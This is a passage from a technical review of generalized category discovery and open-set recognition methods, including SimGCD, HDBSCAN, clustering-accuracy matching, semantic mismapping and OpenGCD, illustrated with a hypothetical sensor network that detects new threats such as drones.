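Both losses are necessary. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, k-means on the original DINO embeddings was 50.8% accurate on new classes. Training with the labelled loss alone lowered this to 35.0%, because it fitted the embedding to the known classes. Training with both losses raised accuracy to 56.6%, and keeping the labelled points in their known classes during k-means raised it to 66.5%. On new bird species, the full method reached 48.7%, twice the accuracy of the adapted AutoNovel.

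### SimGCD's trained classifier

In *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, Wen, Zhao and Qi returned to a trained classifier with SimGCD, which they built on the same contrastive losses. A classifier performed well when they gave it the true labels for all the data, so they blamed the weaker results of earlier methods on the labels those methods had generated for unlabelled inputs. One of those methods, UNO+, wrongly assigned images from new classes to known ones, and these made up 15.6% of all the unlabelled CIFAR-100 images.

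SimGCD gives every class, known or new, a prototype $c_k$, which is a vector adjusted during training. For an embedding $h$, the probability of class $k$ depends on the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $c_k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(h,c_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,c_j)/\tau}}$$

SimGCD trains its classifier on labelled inputs in the usual way. For unlabelled inputs, it uses self-distillation, in which the network's prediction for one altered copy of an input becomes the target for another copy. The target is computed at a lower temperature, which puts more of the probability on the top class. If an input's cosine similarities to two classes are 0.6 and 0.5, a temperature of 0.1 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.04 gives a target of 92% and 8%. Replacing the earlier way of generating labels with self-distillation improved accuracy on new classes by 26 points on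 CIFAR-100 and 13 points on birds.

Self-distillation alone would be satisfied by assigning every unlabelled input to the same class with full confidence. SimGCD prevents this with an entropy term. Let $q$ be the target and $\bar p$ the average prediction over a batch. The loss for unlabelled inputs is

$$L_u = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k \;-\; \varepsilon H(\bar p), \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

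with the first part averaged over the batch. The entropy $H$ is zero when all inputs fall into one group and highest when all groups are equally large. With five groups of equal size it is 1.61, but if one is empty and the other four are equal it is 1.39, so filling the empty group lowers the loss.

Later work on the same type of classifier confirmed that the entropy term matters. Vaze and colleagues developed μGCD, a successor to SimGCD that takes its training targets from a slowly updated copy of the network, which reduces the effect of errors in any one batch. Removing the entropy term lowered μGCD's accuracy on birds from 65.7% to 42.0%. When they also let the class vectors vary in length, the vectors for new classes shrank and the classifier assigned every image to a known class.

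A preference for equal groups is less suitable when new classes are rare. If 24 of the sensor network's 600 rejected events are drones and the method has five groups, the entropy term favours putting 120 events in each, which means filling out the drone group with trucks or cars. A moderate weight $\varepsilon$ can still work with some imbalance. On plant specimens with very uneven class sizes, SimGCD outperformed the baseline by 36.4% to 27.0% on new species. But too much weight can reduce accuracy on new classes, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often perform poorly when classes have few examples.

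SimGCD also improved on the baseline when both used identical embeddings, which shows that the trained classifier contributed to the gain. It is faster too, because it compares each input with the prototypes instead of clustering the whole collection. It labelled 960,000 ImageNet images in 0.6 hours, compared with 7.7 hours for the baseline. During training, accuracy on known classes peaks early and then slowly declines while accuracy on new classes rises, so stopping early favours the known classes at the expense of the new ones.

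### Changes in 2025 and 2026

DebGCD, introduced in 2025, adds a form of open-set rejection to a discovery method. It trains a yes-or-no classifier for each known class and uses the classifiers' outputs to estimate how likely each unlabelled input is to be known or new. It reached 65.3% accuracy on car photographs, compared with 53.8% for SimGCD.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Retrieval*, added a way to group new inputs by their resemblance to known classes. Their method, RPC, describes each input by its cosine similarity to every known-class prototype:

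$$r(x) = \big[\cos(h,c_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(h,c_C)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of known classes. Two drone recordings might both have similarities of 0.1 to people, 0.1 to animals, 0.3 to cars and 0.5 to trucks. For inputs that are probably new, RPC adds the loss

$$L_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j s_{ij}\,\lVert r(x_i)-r(x_j)\rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the estimated chance that an input is new and $s_{ij}$ measures how similar two embeddings are. Training thus gives inputs with similar embeddings similar lists of resemblances. A separate part of RPC passes information from labelled examples to unlabelled inputs that are probably known.

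Removing $L_{\text{new}}$ lowered RPC's accuracy on new bird species from 64.8% to 61.5%. But the whole method improved only slightly on DebGCD, from 66.3% to 67.1% on all birds and from 65.3% to 65.5% on cars. It may also suit the sensor network less well than birds, because the bird test has 100 known classes and the sensor network has only four. Two different new classes could easily have the same similarities to those four.

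Better embeddings can matter more than better grouping. On birds, replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised plain k-means accuracy from 34.3% to 67.6%, about the same as RPC with the older DINO. On aircraft, however, k-means with DINOv2 reached only 18.9%, compared with 62.1% for RPC. The DINOv2 embedding already separates bird species well, but a method has to learn from labels which differences between aircraft matter. The survey by He and colleagues also found that large pretrained networks help, and listed assigning inputs to groups as a remaining problem.

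Some methods also use language to guide the grouping. *GET* (2024) adds text information to CLIP's image embeddings, and *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses a separate text prompt for each criterion, such as colour or shape. Both rely on vision-language models, so neither applies directly to vibration recordings.

### When known classes help and when they mislead

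Clevr-4 shows how far labels can redirect a grouping. The first row below gives the results without labels. In the other two, the methods had labelled examples of five of the ten classes. The figures are accuracies on all unlabelled images, about a third of which belonged to known classes:

| Method | Texture | Shape | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
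| SimGCD, starting from DINOv2 | 76.5% | 99.9% | 87.4% | 51.3% |
| SimGCD, small network without pretraining | 58.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 67.6% |

With labels, SimGCD recovered most of the colour classes that k-means had missed. But pretraining left a bias that labels didn't fully remove, and a small network trained from scratch did better on colour and number. A stronger embedding reduces the problem. *GET* reports that with CLIP, methods reach almost 99% on shape, colour and number, and only texture remains difficult.

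The altered copies used in training also affect the grouping, because the neural network learns to treat them as equivalent and ignore whatever the alterations change. Vaze and colleagues found that changing the colours in these copies made grouping by colour much worse, and that heavy cropping made grouping by number of objects much worse. In the sensor network, randomly changing the strength of each signal could hide the difference between light and heavy vehicles.

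Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones*, explain mathematically when labels help discover unknown classes. They model the data as a graph in which the link between two images is stronger the more often they are matched during training. Labels add links within each known class.

In a small example, a user wants to group four unlabelled images by colour: a red cube, a red sphere, a blue cube and a blue sphere. Links between objects of the same shape are slightly stronger than links between objects of the same colour, so without labelled images the method groups them by shape. Adding labelled grey cylinders doesn't change the grouping, because they share neither colour nor shape with the four images. Adding labelled red cylinders strengthens the link between the two red objects, and the method then groups by colour without error, provided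 the shape links are less than 1.5 times as strong as the colour links.

Labels can also make the grouping worse. If the colour links are slightly stronger from the start, the method would group by colour without labels. Adding labelled grey cubes strengthens the connection between the red and blue cubes, and the method switches to grouping by shape.

For larger datasets, Sun and colleagues derive an approximate upper bound on the number of errors among $N$ unlabelled inputs from $K$ new classes:

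$$\text{errors} \lesssim \frac{2N}{K}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k\,(1-\kappa_k^2) + \text{approximation error}\right)$$

$T_k$ measures how much of the information that distinguishes class $k$ is missing from the embedding. The coverage $\kappa_k$ measures how well knowledge from the known classes matches that missing information. If coverage is complete ($\kappa_k = 1$), class $k$ adds nothing to the sum. The bound applies to the best possible linear classifier on the embeddings, and clustering can do worse. Operators can't calculate the coverage in advance, because that requires the true labels of the new classes.

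Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, found harmful labels in practice. They took ImageNet classes from 30 broad categories, such as fruit, and chose known classes either from the same categories as the new ones or from different categories. They then trained each method on the same images with and without the known labels. For UNO, the best of the three methods they compared this way, the accuracies on new classes were:

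| New classes | Known classes | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Similar | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| First set | Dissimilar | 80.3% | 77.2% |
| Second set | Similar | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Second set | Dissimilar | 85.3% | 77.5% |

Labels from dissimilar classes lowered accuracy in both cases, by three and eight points. Labels from similar classes helped in one case and made no clear difference in the other.

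Factors other than similarity also matter, since AutoNovel lost nearly ten points on the first set even with labels from similar classes. The two groups of researchers also got opposite results on the same data, CIFAR-100 with 50 known and 50 new classes. Labels raised the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' own method from 53.3% to 64.0% but lowered UNO's from 64.1% to 62.2%. The difference may be because labels help most when a method learns little from the images alone.

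Li and colleagues propose a way to check whether training with the known labels improves the grouping, without needing the true labels of the new classes. An operator trains one network with the known labels and another without them, clusters the unlabelled inputs with each, and measures how far apart the groups are in each embedding. The network with the better separated groups should group the inputs more accurately. The check agreed with the actual accuracies in four of six tests, and in the other two the accuracies were too close to call. But separation can be high even for the wrong grouping. For example, k-means on DINOv2 would separate the Clevr-4 images very well by shape even if the user wanted them grouped by colour.

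True labels can be combined with labels generated from the images. When the known classes were dissimilar, a weight of 25% on the true labels and 75% on the generated ones worked two to three points better than using either kind alone.

### Density-based clustering, which can leave inputs ungrouped

AutoNovel, SimGCD and k-means put every input into a group. If the collection consists mostly of odd recordings of known classes, some groups will contain events that have little in common. Density-based clustering forms groups only where many inputs lie close together and can leave the rest ungrouped as "noise".

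HDBSCAN, a widely used algorithm of this type, needs neither labels nor the number of groups. Its user chooses how many inputs a group must contain. It first computes each input's core distance, $d_{\text{core}}$, which is the distance to its $m$th nearest neighbour for a chosen $m$. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) gives the adjusted distance between two inputs as

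$$d_{\text{reach}}(a,b) = \max\{d_{\text{core}}(a),\ d_{\text{core}}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

Suppose two inputs are 1 unit apart but have few other neighbours, so their core distances are 4.5 and 5. Their adjusted distance is 5. Two inputs 1 unit apart in a dense group, where every core distance is below 1, keep their distance of 1. The adjustment therefore moves isolated inputs further away without stretching dense groups.

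HDBSCAN then connects all inputs with the shortest possible set of links and removes the links one at a time, starting with the longest. As the data split, it ignores pieces below the minimum size and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of distances. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, applied one distance threshold everywhere, which works poorly when some groups are denser than others (*Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, 2017).

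Several recent systems use HDBSCAN to group inputs they can't yet classify. *Face-trace* (2026), which identifies the generators of synthetic face images, applies it to rejected images and sets the minimum group size to 90. *UniMem* (2026) keeps ungrouped inputs for later rounds of clustering, when more examples may have arrived. *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes* (2024) uses HDBSCAN to group the senders of unsolicited internet traffic.

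The main risk is that HDBSCAN leaves almost everything ungrouped. In tests on neural-network radio receivers, *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) found that between 59% and 97% of samples stayed ungrouped with a baseline method. HDBSCAN grouped none of the samples when run on the network's unprocessed internal values, probably because distances become less informative when each input consists of very many numbers. Compressing the data first with UMAP, a common remedy, generally left even more samples ungrouped. If every input must have a group, one can assign the leftovers to the groups of their nearest grouped neighbours, as *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) does for documents. In a warning system, that would group the stray trucks with the drones.

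The minimum group size also determines how soon a new class can appear. With a minimum of 90, the sensor network would need at least three months to form a drone group. A minimum of ten would shorten the wait to ten days at best, but more groups would form by chance.

HDBSCAN suits the sensor network's rejected events better than SimGCD because most of them belong to no new class and the number of new classes is unknown. SimGCD is the better choice for a large collection with many examples of each new class. The operators can also train the embedding with the baseline's contrastive losses and then run HDBSCAN on it. The embedding would still use the known labels to separate events by the differences that matter, and HDBSCAN could leave stray events ungrouped. The densest group might still not be a new class, for example if it contains a hundred trucks on frozen ground.

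## Checking whether the groups are real classes

Clustering produces groups whether or not the data contains new classes. On a benchmark, researchers can check the groups against true labels withheld from the method. Operators have no such labels for a new threat, so they have to judge a group by indirect signs.

### Clustering accuracy and the matching step

Group numbers carry no meaning. A method may put the drones in group 2 on one run and in group 5 on the next, so the evaluator has to match groups to classes before counting correct inputs. If input $i$ has true class $y_i$ and the method places it in group $g_i$, clustering accuracy over $N$ inputs is

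$$\text{ACC} = \max_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i : m(g_i) = y_i\}$$

where $m$ runs over all ways of pairing each group with a different class. Suppose a method sorts 150 events from three new classes, with 50 events each, as follows:

| | Drones | Excavators | Rockslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 10 | 45 |

Pairing group 1 with drones, group 2 with excavators and group 3 with rockslides gets 40 + 30 + 45 = 115 events right, or 76.7%. The next best pairing gets 60. With 200 classes there are too many pairings to try them all, so evaluators use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one efficiently.

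Each class can be matched to only one group, and Vaze and colleagues count every input in a leftover group as wrong, so a method can't score well by making many tiny, pure groups. A method that put each of the 150 events in its own group would get three right, or 2%.

Clustering accuracy is the share of inputs grouped correctly, so a tiny class hardly affects it. Suppose the 150 events are instead 74 excavators, 74 rockslides and two drones. A method that groups the excavators and rockslides perfectly but puts both drones with the rockslides gets 148 right. Its accuracy is 98.7%, even though it missed both drones. Averaging the accuracies of the three classes would give 67%. In the sensor network, if 24 of a month's 600 rejected events were drones, a method could miss all of them and still reach 96% accuracy.

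### Estimating the number of new classes

Most benchmark results come from methods that were given the correct number of classes, which has to be estimated in real use. *SEAL* (2025), which introduced a discovery method based on hierarchies of classes, uses the correct number in its main experiments and reports that most of the literature does the same.

Vaze and colleagues run k-means on the labelled and unlabelled inputs together for several cluster counts $k$, and compute the clustering accuracy on the labelled inputs alone. They keep the $k$ with the highest accuracy, using Brent's search algorithm to avoid testing every value. Suppose there are 100 labelled events from each of the four known classes. If $k$ is too low, cars and trucks may share a cluster, so 100 events count as wrong and accuracy is 75%. If $k$ is too high, the trucks may split 60 to 40 between two clusters, so 40 events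 count as wrong and accuracy is 90%. An older version by Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman hides the labels of some known classes. According to He and colleagues, it picks the count that best combines recovery of those hidden classes with well-separated clusters.

These methods work best with many known classes. With only four, two new groups could merge or split without moving any labelled events, so the score would not change.

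Other methods adjust the number of classes as they go. GPC models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings and splits or merges clouds during training. Zhao and Han (2025), in *Generalized Category Discovery under the Long-Tailed Distribution*, count dense regions instead, because k-means assumes clusters of roughly equal size. They look for density peaks, inputs whose surroundings are more crowded than those of any of their nearest neighbours. A large class can produce several peaks, so when two peaks share many neighbours, they keep only the denser one. A small class can also have a peak, but a tiny one cannot. For example, if there are only two drones and the method uses ten nearest neighbours, at least nine of each drone's neighbours come from other classes.

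He and colleagues collected the estimates that several methods produced with the DINO network. The counts include the known classes:

| Method | Birds | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 196 | 100 | 100 |
| Vaze and colleagues (several counts) | 231 | 230 | 100 | 109 |
| GPC (splitting and merging) | 212 | 201 | 100 | 103 |
| DCCL (linked communities) | 172 | 192 | 146 | 129 |
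| CMS (step-by-step merging) | 170 | 156 | 97 | 116 |

About half the classes in the bird and car tests were already known, so the percentage error is larger for the number of new classes than for the total. An estimate of 231 bird species is 15.5% too high overall, but it amounts to 131 new species when there were 100. CMS's estimate for cars amounts to 58 new models when there were 98.

Overestimating the number of classes did little harm in tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*. They trained SimGCD with 132 outputs for the 98 new car models, and its accuracy on new cars was 44.5%, against 44.6% with the correct number. On birds, overestimating by 31 species raised accuracy on new classes from 58.1% to 60.2%. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) reports a larger loss when data arrive in stages, where estimating the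 number at each stage lowered overall accuracy by about 5.7 points on average. For operators, an overestimate can also split one new threat into two candidate classes, each with half the evidence.

### Benchmark scores for known and new classes

Evaluators usually match groups to classes once, over the whole unlabelled collection, then report accuracy separately for known and new classes. On photographs of cars, SimGCD starting from DINO scored 71.9% on known car models and 45.0% on new ones. Starting from the stronger DINOv2, it scored 81.9% and 66.6%.

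Two papers from late 2026 improved earlier methods. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, trained known and new classes in separate parts of the embedding, and their best result on new cars came from adding this to CMS. Wang and colleagues added two losses to GET, the method that uses text information from CLIP. The table compares both with HypCD, a method from 2025 that places embeddings in a curved space suited to hierarchies:

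| Method | Pretrained network | Known cars | New cars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD (2023) | DINO | 71.9% | 45.0% | 26.9 |
| SimGCD (2023) | DINOv2 | 81.9% | 66.6% | 15.3 |
| HypCD (2025) | DINOv2 | 93.3% | 79.2% | 14.1 |
| CMS with separate training (2026) | DINOv2 | 88.9% | 78.7% | 10.2 |
| GET with two added losses (2026) | CLIP | 88.3% | 79.3% | 9.0 |

The best 2026 results on new cars are therefore about level with HypCD's. *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) reports a bigger improvement over its baselines. It adds a module that describes images through a small set of shared components, which raised accuracy on new cars by an average of six points across four methods.

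Much of the narrowing of the gap on cars comes from better pretrained networks. *Fourier Self-Supervision for Fine-Grained Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) compares methods by their average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft. With DINO as the pretrained network, the 2022 baseline scored 51.8% on known classes and 41.8% on new ones, and DebGCD scored 72.4% and 60.5% in 2025. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both, but the gap grew from 10.0 to 11.9 points. New classes aren't always harder. With DINOv2, HypCD scored 93.4% on new bird classes and 85.3% on known ones.

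Liu, Tian and colleagues trace the gap to competition within the embedding. They separated the directions along which a trained SimGCD network's embeddings vary most from the rest. On CIFAR-100, using only the leading directions raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points but lowered it on new classes by 24.7. Using only the remaining directions raised accuracy on new classes by 4.1 points. Training with labels seems to make the embedding emphasize differences between known classes over differences that would separate new ones. When they applied the labelled loss to the leading directions and the unlabelled loss to the rest, SimGCD's accuracy with DINO rose from 45.0% to 50.6% on new cars and from 71.9% to 80.6% on known ones.

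Overall accuracy can mislead, so it helps to check accuracy on known and new classes separately. In *Component Adaptive Clustering for Generalized Category Discovery*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 59.6% accuracy on all cars for their method, AdaGCD, and 57.3% for LegoGCD. Yet both methods score 75.7% on known cars, and AdaGCD scores lower on new ones, at 44.2% against 48.4%, so its overall accuracy cannot be higher if both were tested on the same images. AdaGCD's overall figures for birds and aircraft equal the unweighted average of its known and new scores, although about two-thirds of the test images belong to new classes.

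### Semantic mismapping

The matching step can also count errors as correct answers. It treats all outputs as interchangeable, which is reasonable for k-means clusters. But SimGCD learns its "truck" output from labelled trucks, so that output has a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues use the term "semantic mismapping" for matching that overrides such a meaning.

Their example, applied to the sensor network, has 51 trucks and 51 drones. The classifier labels 7 trucks "truck" and puts the other 44 in a new group. It labels 46 drones "truck" and puts the other 5 in the new group. It is right on only 12 of the 102 events. But the matching can pair the "truck" output with drones and the new group with trucks, which counts 90 events as correct. In a warning system this would hide the most serious error, since a drone labelled "truck" raises no alarm.

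Wang and colleagues propose keeping the known outputs fixed and matching only the new groups to the new classes. A known input in a new group, or a new input with a known label, is then always wrong. They scored the same predictions both ways:

| Test | Method and network | New classes, usual matching | New classes, fixed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimGCD, DINO | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cars | SimGCD, DINO | 44.6% | 42.7% |
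| Cars | GET-TAR, CLIP | 72.8% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SimGCD, DINO | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Herbarium 19 | SimGCD, DINO | 36.7% | 17.7% |
| Herbarium 19 | SimGCD, CLIP | 38.3% | 12.6% |

On Herbarium 19, the collection of plant specimens with very uneven class sizes, the correction changed which methods looked best. Among seven systems, SimGCD with CLIP fell from second place to last, and ProtoGCD, another trained classifier, rose from sixth to first. SelEx, which groups with k-means, fell only from 30.1% to 28.2%. It had scored below SimGCD on new plants before the correction but was well ahead afterward. SimGCD's apparent strength on uneven classes therefore came largely from the scoring.

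The two losses that Wang and colleagues added to GET also reduce the underlying errors. One makes the average share of predictions that go to new classes match the expected share of new inputs, and the other pushes the new classes' prototypes apart. On Herbarium 19, the losses raised SimGCD's corrected accuracy with CLIP from 12.6% to 43.6% on new species, but lowered it from 77.3% to 57.9% on known ones. For that result, the expected share was calculated from the benchmark's true labelling fraction. With an estimate in its place, which a warning system would also have to use, accuracy on new species was 32.7%.

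### What the benchmarks assume

The bird benchmark has about 30 photographs of each species, and the car benchmark has about 41 of each model. The aircraft benchmark has 67 per class, and CIFAR-100 has 500. Classes within each dataset are similar in size. About two-thirds of the unlabelled birds belong to new species, whereas at most 5% of the sensor network's rejected events belong to unknown classes, and there may be several such classes.

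Benchmarks also supply all the data at once, and most methods are tested on the same unlabelled images they trained on, as noted by He and colleagues. They also list results for data that arrive in stages, with 70% of the classes known at the start and a further 10% appearing in each of three later batches. On new car classes, SimGCD scored 16.5% here, and PromptCCD, a method designed for staged data, scored 36.8%. SimGCD scored 45.0% on the usual test, which suggests that discovery is considerably harder when data arrive in stages, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the classes were divided differently.

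Evidence on unbalanced classes comes mainly from Herbarium 19. The highest accuracy on new species in He and colleagues' survey is SEAL's 48.2%, which the usual matching may inflate. That figure also averages over all the new species, so it doesn't show how well SEAL did on the rarest. "Few-shot category discovery" refers to having few labelled examples of each known class, not few examples of each new class.

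The operators can fill part of this gap with their own data. They could train the network without any animal events, mix 24 animal events with 576 rejected events from cars, trucks and people, and see whether the method puts the animal events in one group. Repeating this with fewer events, and with each known class in turn, would show roughly how large a class must be before the method finds it. Animals may be easier to group than drones, so the result would only be a rough guide.

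### Checks without labels for the new classes

A simple check for chance groups is to run the same clustering on rejected events that people have already assigned to known classes. If 600 such events usually produce three groups of ten or more, a group of ten among unidentified events is weak evidence of a new class, but a group of 50 would deserve more attention.

Resampling shows whether a group depends on a few events. The operators draw a random 80% of the events, cluster them again, and find the new group that overlaps most with the original. Suppose the sample includes 19 of the original group's 24 suspected drones, and the best-matching new group has 20 events, 17 of them suspected drones. The two sets share 17 of 22 distinct events, an overlap of 77%. If the overlap averages near 100% over many repeats, the group is stable. It may still not be a real class, because trucks on frozen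 ground could form an equally stable group.

Separation measures how far a group lies from the others. A common measure is the silhouette score, which *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* also uses to estimate the number of classes. For an event with average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group and average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

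If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the event clearly belongs to its group, and a negative score means another group is closer. When Wang and colleagues plotted new plant species from Herbarium 19, several formed clear clusters in the embeddings of GET and GET-TAR, even though both systems had a corrected accuracy of only about 17% on new species.

Agreement between different kinds of sensor is stronger evidence, provided the sensors don't share sources of error. Suppose the operators group the 600 events once by vibration and once by sound. One vibration group has 24 events, one sound group has 30, and 20 events are in both. By chance, they would share about one event (24 × 30 / 600 = 1.2). Something real probably links these 20 events, although strong wind could also cause the overlap by affecting both sensors.

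The time and place of the events help to rule out such causes. If almost all the events came from one sensor on one night, the operators can check that sensor's recordings of ordinary trucks from the same night. If those recordings have changed in the same way, the weather or a fault is a more likely explanation than a new class.

None of these checks can replace an expert who looks at the events themselves. The expert should see a random selection rather than the events closest to the group's centre, which are likely to be the purest. If six of the 24 events were really trucks, a random ten would contain no trucks only about 2% of the time, so finding ten drones out of ten would be good evidence that most of the group are drones. Mixing in a few events from other groups, without saying which, tests whether the expert can tell the difference.

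Experts can also answer questions about pairs, such as whether two events have the same kind of source. A method tested by He and colleagues estimates the number of classes from such answers. Using 0.1% of the possible pairs among the labelled images, it estimated 202 bird species when there were 200 and 194 car models when there were 196. It was less accurate on aircraft, estimating 123 variants when there were 100. For a candidate class, the most useful pairs combine an event inside the group with a nearby event outside it, because the answers show whether the group is missing members or is only part of a known class.

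## Turning rejected inputs into new classes

After an expert confirms that a group of rejected events is a new class, the classifier still has to learn it. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) introduced a single task, called open world recognition, that covers rejection, labeling and learning. The system rejects and stores inputs that fit no known class. People label the stored inputs, and the system adds each new class to the classifier once it has enough examples. Later systems group the stored inputs before anyone labels them, which combines open-set recognition with novel class discovery.

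### Adding a class by storing its mean

Bendale and Boult wanted to add classes without rebuilding the classifier, because training a deep network on 1,000 classes took five or six days at the time. Their algorithm, Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO), keeps only the mean $\mu_k$ of each class. It also uses a matrix $W$, learned once from the initial classes, that rescales the features so that distances separate those classes well. The score for class $k$ is

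$$f_k(x) = c\left(1 - \frac{\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_k\rVert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The score is positive only within a distance $\tau$ of the class mean. NNO rejects an input when no class has a positive score, and otherwise picks the class with the highest one. To add a class, it averages the labelled examples and stores the result.

Suppose each event is a single number, the truck mean is 5 and $\tau$ is 3, so NNO accepts anything between 2 and 8 as a truck. It rejects three drones at 11, 12 and 13. An expert labels them, and NNO stores a drone mean of 12, so it now accepts anything between 9 and 15 as a drone. It labels the next drone, at 10, correctly. But it also labels an excavator at 14 as a drone, which it would have rejected before the drone class was added. Each added class widens the range of inputs that NNO accepts, and it can no longer reject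 unknown objects that fall in the added part.

In the largest test, NNO started with 200 ImageNet classes, learned 300 more in steps of 100, and was then tested with 500 unknown classes. Its accuracy was almost 74% better than that of the same kind of classifier without rejection. That baseline is weak, since a classifier that can't reject gets every unknown image wrong. NNO's speed at adding classes is more impressive. Learning $W$ took 22 hours, but adding a class took only the time needed to compute a mean.

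NNO uses the same $\tau$ for every class, including new ones, but a radius that suits trucks may be too wide for drones. *Online Open World Recognition* (2016) drops the fixed threshold and updates both the classifier and the distance measure after every input. However, its procedure is given the correct label for each input, so the sensor network would need 10,000 labels a day.

### Thirty days of stored events

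In 30 days the sensor network records 300,000 events, 30 of them from unknown classes. With a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 5%, about 15,000 known events and 24 unknown ones enter the store. Unknown events therefore make up 0.16% of the events the discovery method has to group. An expert who checked 100 stored events at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one of the 24.

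The operators can raise that share with a stricter threshold or with a second filter, such as a camera that examines only the rejected events. Suppose the stricter threshold lowers the false rejection rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 50%. Suppose also that the second filter discards 90% of the known events it receives and 20% of the unknown ones. The last column assumes three minutes of an expert's time per event:

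| Set-up | Known events stored | Unknown events stored | Unknown share | Unknown events lost | Hours to check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false rejection rate | 15,000 | 24 | 0.16% | 6 | 751 |
| With second filter | 1,500 | 19 | 1.3% | 11 | 76 |
| Stricter threshold | 600 | 15 | 2.4% | 15 | 31 |
| Both | 60 | 12 | 17% | 18 | 4 |

The combination cuts the work to half a day, but it loses 18 of the 30 unknown events. If the remaining 12 divide evenly between two new classes, each class has six events, which is below a minimum group size of ten. Waiting longer brings in more unknown events, but their share stays the same because known events increase in proportion.

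The numbers in the table also depend on the filter's mistakes being unrelated to the threshold's. If fog makes the camera less reliable on the same nights that wet ground changes the vibrations, the filter will remove fewer trucks than the table shows. Both steps failed to recognize the 60 known events that remain, so many of them may share a cause and form a denser group than the drones do.

### OpenGCD: grouping before labelling

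Bendale and Boult left people to sort the rejected inputs by hand. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *OpenGCD*, added a grouping step to reduce that work. Their system uses embeddings from a DINO network that stays fixed throughout. It also keeps a fixed total number of labelled examples, which it divides equally among the known classes and picks to be as varied as possible. Each round has five steps:

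1. Train a new classifier on the kept examples.
2. For each input, compute $p_0 = \alpha\,(1 - \max_k p_k)$, and reject the input if $p_0$ is larger than every class probability $p_k$.
3. Group the rejected inputs with the modified k-means that holds labelled examples in their own classes. Inputs that land in a known class return to it.
4. Have a person correct each of the remaining groups and name its class.
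5. Add the newly labelled inputs, choose the kept examples again, and return to step 1.

The second step is equivalent to rejecting any input whose maximum softmax probability is below $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 75% when $\alpha$ is 3.

Gao and colleagues ran three rounds of new classes on each of three datasets. The grouping score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known classes and clustering accuracy on new ones, so a failure on either pulls it down (90% and 10% give 18%). These are the results with a support vector machine, the best of their three classifiers overall:

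| Test | Known classes, start to end | Known accuracy, start | Known accuracy, end | Grouping score, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 to 10 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 68.5%, 91.7%, 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 to 100 | 91.9% | 83.2% | 62.6%, 50.5%, 38.9% |
| Birds | 80 to 200 | 85.7% | 75.8% | 29.6%, 7.3%, 32.0% |

Grouping works on CIFAR-10, where each round adds two everyday classes. On birds, the groups are so mixed that the person in step 4 must do most of the sorting. The experiment also assumes that this person corrects every group before the next round, so grouping errors don't build up as they would with rushed labellers.

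Labelling by group is somewhat less accurate than labelling each input individually, even with perfect correction. After two rounds on birds, a version with a different classifier was 45.9% accurate on the known classes, compared with 47.7% when people had labelled every rejected input. The person in step 4 sees only the groups that look new, so an unknown bird that k-means assigns to a known species never gets its label.

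These tests contain a far higher proportion of inputs from new classes than a warning system would receive. The first CIFAR-10 round has 12,000 images from new classes and 4,000 from known ones.

### One training loss for known, new and unknown classes

OpenGCD never adjusts its embeddings to the new classes. Jia and Chan, in *GII*, train a single network on labelled known classes and unlabelled new ones, and also expect it to reject classes that appear only later. If $V_j$ is the average squared distance of a class's members from their centre, the loss is

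$$L = \max_{j\,\in\,\text{known}} V_j \;+\; \max_{k\,\in\,\text{new}} V_k \;-\; \min_{a\neq b}\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 \;-\; H$$

K-means supplies the centres of the new groups and updates them during training. The first two terms shrink the most spread-out known class and the most spread-out new group. The third pushes apart the two closest centres, and the entropy $H$ prevents a single catch-all group, as in SimGCD. Tight, well-separated classes should leave empty space between them, where unknown inputs can fall.

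Jia and Chan tested the method with six known classes, two new ones and the rest unknown. On handwritten digits, it was 93.6% accurate on known classes, 85.4% on new ones and 81.7% on unknown ones. On Microsoft's collection of malware families, the accuracies were 94.2%, 63.0% and 83.4%. The result for new families was hardly better than the 62.5% from running k-means on embeddings trained with only the known classes. With true labels for the new families, it was 91.6%.

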